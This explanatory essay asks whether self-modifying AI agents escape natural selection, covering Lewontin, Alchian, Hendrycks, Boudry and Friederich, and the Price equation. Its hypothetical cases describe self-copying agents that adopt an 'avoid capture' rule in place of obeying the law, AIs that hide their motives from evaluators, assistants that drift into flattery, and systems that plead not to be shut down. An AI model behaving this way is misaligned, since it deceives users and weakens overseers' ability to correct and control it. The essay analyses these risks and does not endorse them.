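# Whether an intelligent agent that chooses its own changes escapes natural selection

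## The claim, the opposing view and what selection is

Natural selection is the process by which some kinds of things become more common than others because they leave more copies. Charles Darwin used it to explain how plants and animals come to fit their surroundings although nobody designed them. The reasoning is not limited to living things, and writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether it applies to programs that rewrite themselves. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Self-modification is when an agent changes its own code, instructions or design, or designs its successor. A lineage is an agent together with all its copies and descendants.

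Some writers hold that an agent intelligent enough to choose its own changes escapes natural selection. They argue that evolution improves organisms through copying errors, most of them useless or harmful, and through the early death of organisms that carry the harmful ones. An agent that understands its own design needs neither. It can find a fault, then work out, test and install a repair, all without dying. These writers think "survival of the fittest" is the wrong name for this process, because the agent makes each change for a reason.

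The reply is that a chosen change is still a difference between one agent and another. If copies inherit the difference, and it affects how many copies there are later, the population shifts toward whatever copies best, regardless of why the agent chose the change. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) supports this view in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. He sees no reason to require that variation be random, though he grants that selection may explain less when it is not.

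Part of the disagreement is about what "selection" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes a narrow use, in which selection is one contributor to Darwin's process, from a "capacious" use that covers the whole repeating cycle. People who mean the whole cycle, and count random mutation as part of it, will say that a self-designing agent has escaped selection, while people who mean only the sorting of variants will say that it hasn't. Selection here means this sorting, a change in the make-up of a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others.

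### What selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. A parent's contribution to future generations correlates with that of its offspring (heredity).

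As long as these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin pointed out how little they require. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The conditions also don't specify how the differences arose, and the reply to the claim that an agent escapes selection by choosing its own changes depends on this.

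Lewontin later reworded the heredity condition to require that the trait be inherited, rather than fitness. Godfrey-Smith explains why. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, height runs in families, and in the next generation height no longer affects reproduction. The population has still become taller, although nobody inherited an advantage. Here, variation means differences between members of a population, whatever produced them. Heredity means the tendency of descendants or copies to resemble what they came from. Fitness is the number of descendants or copies a thing leaves, or the resources its descendants receive. Including resources is useful for programs, because one copy may run on a single machine and another on ten thousand.

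A case from Godfrey-Smith's paper shows the process in numbers. Two types of organism, A and B, reproduce by splitting in two. A has the more efficient metabolism and splits after one day, B after two. The A population therefore grows by a factor of 2 a day and the B population by √2, or about 1.41. Start with 10 newly formed A and 90 newly formed B, and count every second day:

| Day | Number of A | Number of B | Share of A |
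|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 2 | 40 | 180 | 18% |
| 4 | 160 | 360 | 31% |
| 6 | 640 | 720 | 47% |
| 8 | 2,560 | 1,440 | 64% |
| 10 | 10,240 | 2,880 | 78% |

After *t* days the ratio of A to B equals its starting value multiplied by (2/√2)^*t*, so it doubles every two days. The B population grows thirty-two-fold, yet its share falls from 90% to 22%. Selection can occur without deaths or a struggle, as long as growth is unequal. Every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, so a measure of fitness has to include how fast the offspring come.

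Suppose that an engineer made the first A, or that a B with a talent for biochemistry redesigned one of its own offspring. The figures in the table would stay the same, but the engineer would be responsible for the top row. Selection multiplies what already exists, so without some source of variation A would never appear. The defender of the claim is right that intelligence can supply variation that selection cannot, but it does not follow that selection stops once that variation exists.

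### How variants arise and what their descendants inherit

Blind variation arises without regard to whether it will help. Some mutations occur far more often than others, but they are still blind because an organism's need for a change does not make that change more probable. Directed variation arises more often in the direction that would help, for instance because someone chose it. Variation can be more or less directed. A programmer who half understands a slow routine might speed it up with one edit in five, while random alterations to the same text might do so once in many thousands. The programmer's edits are directed even though most of them fail.

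Which changes pass to the next generation is a separate question. Under Darwinian inheritance, offspring receive what their parents inherited, apart from changes in copying, so the muscle and knowledge a parent gains during its life are not inherited. Under Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, offspring receive what the parent acquired during its life. In his example, a giraffe stretches for leaves, its neck grows longer, and its young have longer necks. Real giraffes don't inherit this way, but software can, because an agent that learns something and then copies its whole memory passes on what it learned.

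Whether a change is blind or directed is a separate question from how it is inherited, though people often confuse the two. An agent with a corrupted memory file passes the damage to all its copies, which is Lamarckian inheritance of a blind change. When a geneticist edits a seed, the change is directed, but the plant passes it on in the ordinary Darwinian way.

### Early statements

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, made a version of the claim in *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864), within five years of the *Origin of Species*. He argued that selection keeps reshaping an animal's body as its surroundings change. If winters turn colder, for example, the animal must acquire thicker fur or die. Human beings instead put on warmer clothing and build better houses, and when they face larger prey, they make sharper spears.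 They also feed their sick and divide their labour, so that the swift can hunt while the less active fish, and weak limbs or poor eyesight are less dangerous than they are among animals. Wallace concluded that once intellect and sympathy had developed this far, the human body would stay almost unchanged, and man had therefore escaped natural selection.

Wallace gives the reply in the same paper. If wits now keep people alive, differences in wits affect who leaves descendants, and he wrote that the mind became subject to "those very influences from which his body had escaped". In a letter of May 1864, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he told Darwin that man had been changing "almost wholly in the brain & head". Wallace tied all this to a ranking of human races, and he presented the dying out of colonised peoples as selection at work. The ranking has no scientific standing, and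 the point about body and mind does not depend on it. A self-modifying agent goes further than Wallace's toolmaker because it can also redesign its mind. If his pattern carries over, selection would then act on whatever guides the redesign, perhaps the agent's standard for what counts as an improvement.

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, applied the argument to machines. They expected people to design artificial organisms (programs, robots, engineered cells) that would then reproduce and evolve. They expected this evolution to differ fundamentally from that of present-day life, because reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control. In their example, a giraffe realises that its offspring would do better with longer necks and genetically engineers them, rather than stretching its own neck. The giraffe hands down a plan, not a trait it acquired, so "Lamarckian" as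 Farmer and Belin use the word covers directed variation as well as the inheritance of acquired traits.

Farmer and Belin's evidence that such evolution would be fast is human culture, which passes on what people learn and, by their estimate, took perhaps fifty thousand years to go from language to a moon landing. This is decent evidence about speed, but it does not show that selection has stopped. They did not claim that it did, since on their account ideas compete within a culture and the more successful ones replace the rest. Their smaller example was the computer viruses of the late 1980s. Random changes almost always broke these programs, so human programmers supplied nearly all the variation that lasted, but the viruses still formed a family tree with well-defined lineages.

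They also did not think that deliberate design would secure the outcome. They retell Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two hostile powers ring their planet with weapons. Each side learns to jam the other's satellites, so each gives its own satellites more autonomy. Because lifting material into space is hard, the engineers also make the satellites self-reproducing. Somebody chooses every step, yet the ring becomes an ecology of hostile machines that the planet's inhabitants cannot control. As fiction, the story illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it.

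The financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao present a current version in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026). They call it agent-directed evolution when agents generate variants of their own behaviour, evaluate them and keep the best. Coding agents already do this in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, natural selection operates under agent-directed evolution, just as it does under Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution.

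### Three senses of "escape"

"Escape" has been used in several senses. One is *non-random change*, meaning that the agent's changes are directed rather than accidental. To establish this, we compare the agent's changes with random ones and check whether more of the agent's changes help. Farmer and Belin's giraffe escapes in this sense, and so do the geneticist's seeds. This is a modest claim, and it doesn't settle what happens to the population afterwards.

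A second meaning is *improvement without replacement*, in which the agent gets better without worse variants having to die out. Lo and Zhao model this precisely. In their model, the environment changes, and some fraction of the population already behaves in the way the new conditions reward. If behaviour is fixed at birth, the population can improve only as these well-adapted individuals outgrow the others, so it never improves if it starts with none. If individuals learn and pass on what they learn, the badly adapted lineage closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each generation. At one fifth per generation, about a tenth of the gap is left after ten generations, even if no one started with the right behaviour. Selection continues throughout, but it has less variation to act on as the lineages grow alike. Lo and Zhao assume that learning moves in the right direction, so the model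 shows what directed learning would achieve but is not evidence that any given agent is capable of it.

The most demanding sense is *independence of outcome*, meaning that what spreads best does not determine what the agent's lineage values and does in the long run. Nobody can establish this by examining the agent alone, because it depends on the agent's rivals, how faithfully its copies keep its values, and what limits their growth.

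Independence of outcome can fail even when none of an agent's changes are random. Suppose a hundred agents do contract work and spend their earnings on copies of themselves. Each designs its successors with care, and every change works as intended. Ninety-nine of them build in the rule "never break the law". One decides, after equally careful thought, that avoiding capture is enough. (*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses a similar pair of rules, but there human users do the choosing.) The lax lineage has a few more options, and leaves ten copies for every nine that each of the others leaves. After 44 rounds of copying it makes up just over half the population, and after 88 rounds 99% of it. No change was accidental, and each lineage may have become steadily better at its work. Yet most of the population now follows a rule that ninety-nine of the hundred designers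 did not choose, because the lineage with that rule copied fastest.

The growth figures are invented, and the example simply assumes that nothing holds the lax lineage back. Courts might seize its earnings, or customers might refuse to deal with it. If these losses were large enough, the law-abiding rule would spread instead. That would be a better result, but the fastest-spreading rule would still prevail. Independence from selection would require more, such as a way to prevent anyone from founding a lax lineage or to keep the lineages growing at the same rate.

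Independence of outcome is the sense that matters for catastrophic risk. The fear is that very capable systems will end up with aims under which human beings fare badly, and that depends on the aims of the systems that persist and multiply. Hendrycks argues that natural selection, more than human hopes, will mostly determine those aims. If he is right, an agent's skill at redesigning itself offers no protection and may make things worse, because selection would act on more capable variants, and sooner. Non-random change and improvement without replacement affect how quickly a lineage becomes powerful, but they do not determine its aims.

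An agent that had permanently fixed its aims and had no rival able to challenge it would have escaped selection in the demanding sense, but it would not necessarily be safe, because any bad aims would stay bad. Escaping selection would remove one route to disaster, in which aims that spread better gradually displace good ones, but the choice of the original aims would matter as much as before.

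## Whether selection needs random variation

Lewontin's conditions don't specify how the members of a population came to differ, so deliberate change does not exempt an agent from selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, the main critics of applying this argument to AI, grant that natural selection still occurs when guided searches supply the variation, but they dispute what follows. They also point out that an intelligent agent may design the variants or decide which ones to copy. They think the decision about copying matters more, since an intelligent selector changes what the process favours even when the variants are random.

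### Darwin's breeders

Darwin introduced natural selection by first discussing how people breed animals. He began with "methodical selection", in which a breeder picks the parents with an aim in mind. He then described "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without intending to, and finally selection in nature, where nobody picks. The sequence works because all three cases meet Lewontin's conditions.

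Breeders therefore show that intention does not stop selection. But they are weaker evidence about self-modifying agents than they seem, because a breeder mostly chooses among variants that arose blindly. Before modern genetics, breeders did not know the molecular basis of inheritance, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Some plant breeders still irradiate crops and search the resulting mutants for useful traits. An agent that redesigns itself instead produces directed variation. To test whether the argument holds for directed variation, we need a population whose members try to improve themselves. Economists have been arguing about one such population since 1950.

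### Firms

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian wanted to do without the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. A manager who cannot foresee the future has to choose between distributions of possible profits, and if one has a higher average but a greater risk of loss, neither is clearly the maximum. Alchian proposed starting from results instead. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. The profit need not be the largest possible, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, which may be weak.

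He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who drive out of Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are those whose drivers chose that road, through luck rather than foresight. An observer who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the drivers.

Long survival does not prove foresight either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Unless we know how many firms started, we can infer little about a firm's management from its having lasted a hundred years.

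Alchian began by assuming that managers act at random, to see how much that assumption could explain, though he did not believe they really do. He then added imitation, trial and error, and deliberate innovation. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. The scheme works the same way whether an innovation came from a plan or from a botched attempt to copy a rival.

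One of his examples shows how selection can change an industry even if no individual firm changes. Wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each machine now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two kinds of firm start with equal output, and that the labour-saving kind grows by 5% a year while the other shrinks by 5%. After ten years the labour-saving firms produce 73% of the total.

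Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, objected in 1952 to explaining firms by comparison with biology. According to Clement Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she thought such a comparison explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that intention made the difference too large. The people who run firms look for profits and decide to expand, so an account without their motives misses a main cause of what happened. She kept the idea that firms tend to grow, but traced the growth to the businessman's search for profit.

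She also worried, on political grounds, that treating the growth of firms as a law of nature "diverts attention from the importance of human decisions and motives" and makes the result look inevitable. Her example was John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a prize rose that reaches its full splendour only if the gardener sacrifices the buds around it. She acknowledged that Alchian tried to avoid such value judgements, but thought his theory was open to the same basic objections.

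The point about intention goes too far as an objection to Alchian, who stated plainly that purposeful behaviour exists. It is better as a point about explanation, and it can be put in terms from Alchian's own paper. How common a practice becomes depends on how likely anyone is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. If firms try things blindly, survival explains nearly all of why some practices become common. If managers can foresee what will work and try only that, Penrose is right that we have to study the managers.

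Alchian doubted that foresight was good enough for this. He compared a firm improving itself by trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of its own rock, but it may have to climb down first to reach the top of the heap. When conditions keep changing, a firm also cannot compare one trial fairly with the next. Alchian was writing about human managers in 1950, and his doubts would apply less to an agent that could predict the results of its own changes much better.

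The disagreement continued into this century. Levallois quotes a 2007 exchange between Richard Nelson, a founder of evolutionary economics, and two defenders of theories drawn from biology, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson and the management theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen. Nelson wanted economists to study the processes at work in an industry and build the theory around them. Hodgson and Knudsen preferred to start with a general theory of the main features of those processes and derive testable hypotheses from it. Late in life, Penrose told Hodgson that she had revised her opinion and no longer took human deliberation for granted.

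Intention and selection are compatible. Suppose a grocer introduces self-service because he expects it to save wages, and forty years later nearly every grocer has it. His intention explains why the first shop tried it. If the other shops kept counter service and went out of business, selection explains why self-service spread. If their owners saw that it worked and copied it, their intentions explain much of the spread too. Both processes probably occur in most industries.

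### When directed change opposes selection

The source of a change does matter in one respect. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith. It also requires that the trait help cause the differences in how much information individuals leave behind, and that the population retain the variation "without developmental bias", meaning that offspring don't differ from their parents in a consistent direction. If tall parents have more children, but every child grows up shorter than its parents, the population may not get taller.

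Deliberate redesign can be this kind of bias. In the earlier example of agents that do contract work, the lax lineage, whose rule was to avoid capture, left ten copies for every nine left by each strict, law-abiding lineage. Suppose that in every round a fraction *r* of the new lax copies reconsider and adopt the strict rule. If lax agents make up a share *p* of the population, a round of copying produces 10*p* lax copies and 9(1 − *p*) strict ones, or 9 + *p* in all. After the switch, 10*p*(1 − *r*) lax copies remain. The lax share stops changing when *p* = 1 − 10*r*.

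The lax rule settles at 90% of the population if one copy in a hundred reconsiders, and at half if one in twenty does. At one in ten or more, it declines towards zero, even though the agents that hold it still copy faster than the rest. Chosen change can therefore counteract selection, as long as the agents keep making the same correction. But copies also inherit the habit of reconsidering. A lax lineage that lost the habit would keep its full advantage and take a growing share of the population, so chosen change continues to counteract selection only if something prevents such a lineage from arising.

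### From selection to selfish AI

Hendrycks bases his argument on two claims, that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He bases the first on competition. In his example, a company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year stops checking each one, because checking takes time. Later it tells the system to devise the next campaign, and gives it a bank account and the power to hire people. Firms that refuse to do the same fall behind. Hendrycks expects governments and armies to hand over decisions in the same way.

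He then argues that AI systems will meet each of Lewontin's conditions. There will be many different systems, because customers want different things and a group of varied models tends to be more accurate than any single model. Successive systems will resemble each other, because even when engineers train a model from scratch, they reuse the architecture, data and training methods that worked before. And some systems will spread more than others. Systems can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful, and an assistant that has become part of a firm's daily operations will outlast one that is easy to remove.

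Selfishness, as Hendrycks defines it, is behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. It does not require a selfish motive. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, and a gene for sparing all cubs would soon be rare. Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind it would protect humans. Returning favours benefits an agent only while the other party has something to offer, and people may have little to offer machines that outdo them at everything. Favouring relatives would lead AIs to favour other AIs. Competition between groups would give an advantage to groups of AIs that had no humans to support.

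Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover morality by reasoning. Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to stake the future on this, because reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for human beings, and the AI would have to act on them.

None of these steps depends on random change. In Hendrycks's account, users adapt their agents on purpose and AIs edit their own code, so pointing out that the changes are deliberate does not rebut him. His argument depends most on the step from selection to selfishness, and his evidence for that step is weaker. He describes how AI developers moved from chess programs with rules that a person could read, such as IBM's Deep Blue, to systems that learn by themselves and that even their makers do not fully understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property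 for better performance, but it does not show that the systems are becoming selfish.

An AI that uses a better search method than random variation may still be subject to natural selection. Programmers sometimes object that evolution is a slow, clumsy search procedure and that a capable AI would use a better one. They can replace a genetic algorithm, which alters candidate solutions at random and keeps the best, with a faster program. But selection among the systems that exist in the world isn't a program that someone can replace. However an AI produces new code, some of that code may persist and spread more than the rest. Computers also correct nearly all copying errors, so most new variation in software will come from learning and design. Selection then has better variants to act on and need not be slow. It may still be weak, though. If a developer deletes every variant but one before anybody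 uses them, selection in the wider world has almost nothing to act on.

Penrose's worry about inevitability also applies to machines, and Hendrycks shares it. Hendrycks rejects some technologists' view that digital life is the natural next step and that people should let it take over. He thinks selection would produce a bad result, so he wants governments and developers to weaken it.

### Darwinian spaces

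Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks by asking what kind of selection AI systems undergo. Lewontin's conditions set only a minimum, and populations can meet them in very different ways. Godfrey-Smith, in his later book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, compares populations by placing them in a "Darwinian space", where each axis measures one feature of the process. Populations with all the features of the standard biological cases lie in one corner, and marginal cases are further away.

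One of Godfrey-Smith's axes is the accuracy of copying, which has to be high but not perfect. Another is reproductive specialisation, meaning that only certain cells, such as eggs and sperm, give rise to the next generation. A third is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small difference to success, so a population can improve step by step. He also asks how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accidents such as its location. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they spread at different rates but do not mutate. Empires are also marginal because a successful empire grows without producing new ones.

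Boudry and Friederich add axes that matter for technology. Inheritance may run only from parent to offspring, or individuals may also pick up traits from their contemporaries. Changes may come in small steps or in leaps. They think the most important axis is whether change is directed, and here they draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who contrasted random with directed search, bottom-up with top-down design, and processes that nobody understands with those that somebody does. The table compares three cases on most of these axes, but leaves out whether changes come in steps or leaps because that is hard to judge for AI models.

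| | Wild bacteria | Bred dogs | AI models chosen by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation, and genes from other bacteria | Mutation, and the mixing of parents' genes | Design and training, with some trial and error |
| Who decides what to copy | Nobody | The breeder | Developers, customers and regulators |
| Accuracy of copying | High, with rare errors | High, though each parent passes on only half its genes | Nearly perfect for files, but a new version may differ greatly |
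| Lines of descent | Branching, with much exchange between branches | Branching, with little exchange | Tangled, because firms borrow from each other |
| Specialised reproductive cells | No | Yes | No |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Mostly small | From small adjustments to complete redesigns |
| Does success depend on the individual's own features? | Largely | Largely | Partly, and also on the maker's money and customers |

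Dogs are closer than bacteria to the standard case in their reproductive cells and lines of descent, but further from it in having a breeder. AI models are far from it on nearly every row. These cases can't be ranked on a single scale from less to more Darwinian, so we have to ask which rows bear on a given prediction.

Boudry and Friederich's argument about selfishness depends on who decides what to copy. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Dogs fully meet Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is the opposite of selfish. Fighting dogs fit the argument too, because their breeders wanted aggression. On this view, Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition to show that it applies to AI, then predicts the outcome from lions and other animals that nobody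 breeds. This criticism is strong, because the results of blind selection are not evidence about what guided selection will produce.

They regard AI systems as domesticated, meaning that humans control the systems' reproduction. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and what to release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself. Developers also have reason to remove models that deceive or seek power. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) adds that companies hurry to correct chatbots that encourage suicide, and that some models have become so cautious that customers find them boring. AI systems that are domesticated in this sense can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for killing.

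Boudry and Friederich think that companies can compete without making their products less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy produced, although critics had predicted that rival operators would cut corners on safety.

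Boudry and Friederich also suggest that selection will matter less as intelligence increases. Humans have already taken partial control of the evolution of their livestock and crops, and have rewritten laws and languages that once developed without a plan. A superintelligent AI would presumably have more control over its own development, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why it would leave that development to a blind process. They offer this as speculation, but it is close to the claim that an intelligent agent escapes selection.

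### What a defender of Hendrycks can answer

A defender can argue that even when a person guides the selection of models, selection among the companies that make them can be unguided. Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with artificial selection and replied that people nominally in control often choose what competition forces them to. Alchian's account of firms supports him. A developer may spend heavily to make its models honest. If customers cannot tell the difference, a rival that spent the money on speed will take its business, and both the developer and its honest models will disappear.

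Boudry and Friederich reply that markets can also reward safety, as they did with aircraft. Their examples show that competition and safety can go together, but plane crashes are hard to hide, and they kill the airline's own customers. Boudry himself credits much of nuclear power's safety to public fear of radiation. In both industries, outsiders largely set the terms on which firms competed. Boudry and Friederich recognise this, and they also concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and can fail in so many ways. The comparison therefore depends on whether buyers and regulators can see the danger and penalise the developer for it.

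The result of selection also depends on whether the developer can see the trait in question. Darwin wrote that "man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. A dog's temper is easy to observe, and the dog does not know that it is being judged. Boudry and Friederich grant that an AI that understood how people were judging it might hide its motives. They object that this argument is circular, because a system must already be selfish before it has anything selfish to hide. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without an effective response from the designers, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

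The objection counts against the idea that selection would create a scheming machine out of nothing. It is weaker if a little deception arises for some other reason, such as a flaw in training, because tests that catch only clumsy deceivers would then leave the skilful ones for developers to copy.

Hendrycks can also point out that his kind of selfishness involves no scheming. Some of his examples are systems that plead with their users not to turn them off, or that imitate a dead relative. People grow attached to such systems and keep them running, whether or not the systems have motives. But Boudry and Friederich observe that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels in the same way, as cleverly manipulating breeders with floppy ears, and cocker spaniels are not a threat. Hendrycks even counts as selfish a system that puts people out of work without knowing what a person is. A definition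 this wide makes it easy to show that selection favours selfish AI, but harder to show that selfish AI is a catastrophe. To show that, he needs to identify particular traits, such as resisting shutdown or seizing resources, and explain why the people who choose the systems would fail to notice these traits or would tolerate them.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when developers share improvements freely, because it becomes hard to say which model descends from which. The defender's simpler answer is that a trait passed from one company's models to another's has still been copied. In Alchian's economy, where imitation takes the place of heredity, traits normally spread this way. Sharing is a reason to follow individual traits rather than whole models.

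The two sides come closest to agreeing on what would happen if people lost control of copying. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They add that intelligent AIs might instead plan their own evolution, which would be at least as deliberate as breeding. That seems right for a single agent planning for its own lineage. With many such agents, each may plan with great foresight while nobody decides which lineages prosper. Alchian's managers, who all make plans but do not all survive, are a better model for that case than the dog breeder.

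### How much selection explains

Suppose a company offers two versions of an assistant, one candid and one inclined to flatter. Users give the flattering version higher ratings, and the company builds each new version from whichever was rated higher. After several rounds the assistant flatters everyone, though no engineer wanted that. Hendrycks warns of this pattern, noting that people who reward an AI for being right are in practice rewarding it for saying what they already believe. If the company then adds a test for flattery and rejects every version that fails, the trait disappears.

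Lewontin's conditions held both before and after the company introduced the test, so we could not have predicted which way the assistant would change just from knowing that selection was at work. We would also need to know who decides which versions to copy, what they can observe, and what they would lose by choosing differently. Selection explained the spread of flattery better than anybody's intentions did when the company looked only at ratings. Once the company could detect flattery and accept the losses from rejecting it, its intentions explained most of the outcome.

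Selection can therefore act on changes that an agent chose, but how much it explains varies. For bacteria that nobody is breeding, it explains nearly everything about which variants become common. It explains little when one designer understands every variant and can reject any of them without falling behind a rival. AI companies are somewhere between these cases, and selection explains more when competition increases, when their models become harder to inspect, or when they let the models decide what to copy.

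## Separating chosen change from selected change

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides the change in a trait's average value in a population into two parts. One part comes from some members leaving more copies than others, and the other comes from copies differing from their originals.

Price (1970) wrote the equation for genes but pointed out that it also covers selection outside genetics. Suppose that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and that the course doesn't change anyone's IQ. Those who pass will have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled, and the equation gives the difference. If the course also raised everyone's IQ, that gain would appear as a separate term. In an essay published twenty years after his death, Price (1995) hoped to prepare the way for a general theory of selection, as an earlier concept of information had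 prepared the way for Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

### The equation in steps

Each agent in a population has a trait *z*, here the share of its resources it spends on copying itself, and a fitness *w*, the number of successors it leaves. The population averages are z̄ and w̄. The derivation below adapts the one in *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020).

1. Suppose for now that successors are exactly like their parents. An agent with three successors then counts three times in the next generation, so the new average is the average of *w* × *z*, divided by w̄.
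2. Subtract the old average z̄. What remains is the average of *w* × *z* minus w̄ × z̄, all divided by w̄. Statisticians call the quantity above the line the covariance of *w* and *z*. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors.
3. Now let successors differ from their parents, and write *δ* for the average difference between an agent's successors and the agent itself. An agent with three successors contributes its difference three times. This adds the average of *w* × *δ*, divided by w̄.

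With Δz̄ for the change in the average, the result is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + Average(*w* × *δ*)/w̄

The covariance part is the selection term, and the part with *δ* is the transmission term.

Suppose half the agents spend 0.2 of their resources on copying and leave one successor each, while the other half spend 0.6 and leave three. The average share *z* is 0.4 and the average number of successors *w* is 2. The product *w* × *z* is 0.2 for the light copiers and 1.8 for the heavy ones, which averages 1.0. Subtracting 2 × 0.4 leaves a covariance of 0.2, and dividing by 2 gives a selection term of 0.1. Counting the successors directly gives the same result. Of every four, one spends 0.2 and three spend 0.6, so the average rises by 0.1 to 0.5.

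### Fisher's theorem

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. A simple version of it follows from the Price equation if we take fitness itself as the trait and set the transmission term to zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

Δw̄ = Var(*w*)/w̄

A variance is never negative, so under these conditions average fitness cannot fall. In the example, if successors always do as well as their parents, average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5, then to 2.8, and then ever more slowly towards 3. It never passes 3, because selection only multiplies existing designs. The gain from a new and better design would appear in the transmission term.

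Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection describes only the part of the change in fitness that is due to natural selection, and other causes can outweigh that part. Price (1972) explained this to correct the many readers who took Fisher to mean that natural selection always makes populations fitter. Frank (2026) reports in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about how average fitness evolves, and wondered why the geneticist Sewall Wright kept linking the theorem to it. Frank compares Fisher's aim to isolating gravity from the other influences on a moving body, such as friction.

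This matters when agents are crowded. If they fill all the available machines, they can only replace themselves, and average fitness stays at one successor each. Agents that copy themselves more may still displace those that copy less, but each agent's successors face stiffer competition than it did. When the trait is fitness, this loss is part of the transmission term and cancels the gain from selection. Large redesigns can also break the condition that the transmission term is zero, which is why *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) does not rely on the theorem.

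### Adding deliberate redesign

Deliberate redesign appears in the transmission term because it makes successors differ from the agent that designed them. Suppose every agent in the example prefers modest successors and designs them to devote 0.1 less to copying than it does. The table compares this case with exact copying and with a case in which only the light copiers redesign their successors.

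| | Exact copies | All agents design in 0.1 less | Only light copiers design in 0.1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light copiers' successors (one in four) spend | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heavy copiers' successors (three in four) spend | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Selection term | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Transmission term | 0 | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| New average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.475 |

When all the agents redesign in the same way, the average stays at 0.4, even though three quarters of the new agents descend from heavy copiers. Selection is as strong as before, but the agents' choices cancel its effect on the average, so it can't be detected from the average alone.

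If the heavy copiers stop making the correction, the average rises to 0.475. The agents that still make it have the fewest successors, so it affects only one successor in four. Choice can therefore cancel selection when all lineages choose alike, but it cancels much less when the lineages that copy most choose differently.

The earlier example of strict and lax contractors works the same way. One new lax copy in a hundred reconsidered, which held the lax rule at 90% of the population. At that share, selection adds about 0.9 percentage points to the lax share each round, and reconsideration removes the same amount.

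This kind of balance need not last even if every lineage keeps making the correction, because selection uses up the differences between agents that it depends on, while a shared habit of redesign doesn't need those differences. Suppose that agents always leave five successors for each unit of resources they spend on copying, as in the figures above. If every agent designs its successors to spend 0.1 less than it does, a quarter of the second generation spends 0.1 and the rest spends 0.5. With fewer light copiers, there is less variation for selection to act on. The selection term falls to 0.075 while the correction still removes 0.1, so the average drops to 0.375.

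### Selection on the habit of choosing

Like the contractors' habit of reconsidering, the habit of designing modest successors passes from an agent to its successors. When only the light copiers have it, it falls from half of the population to a quarter in one generation. This drop is not yet evidence that the habit reduces copying, because the agents that have it copied less to begin with.

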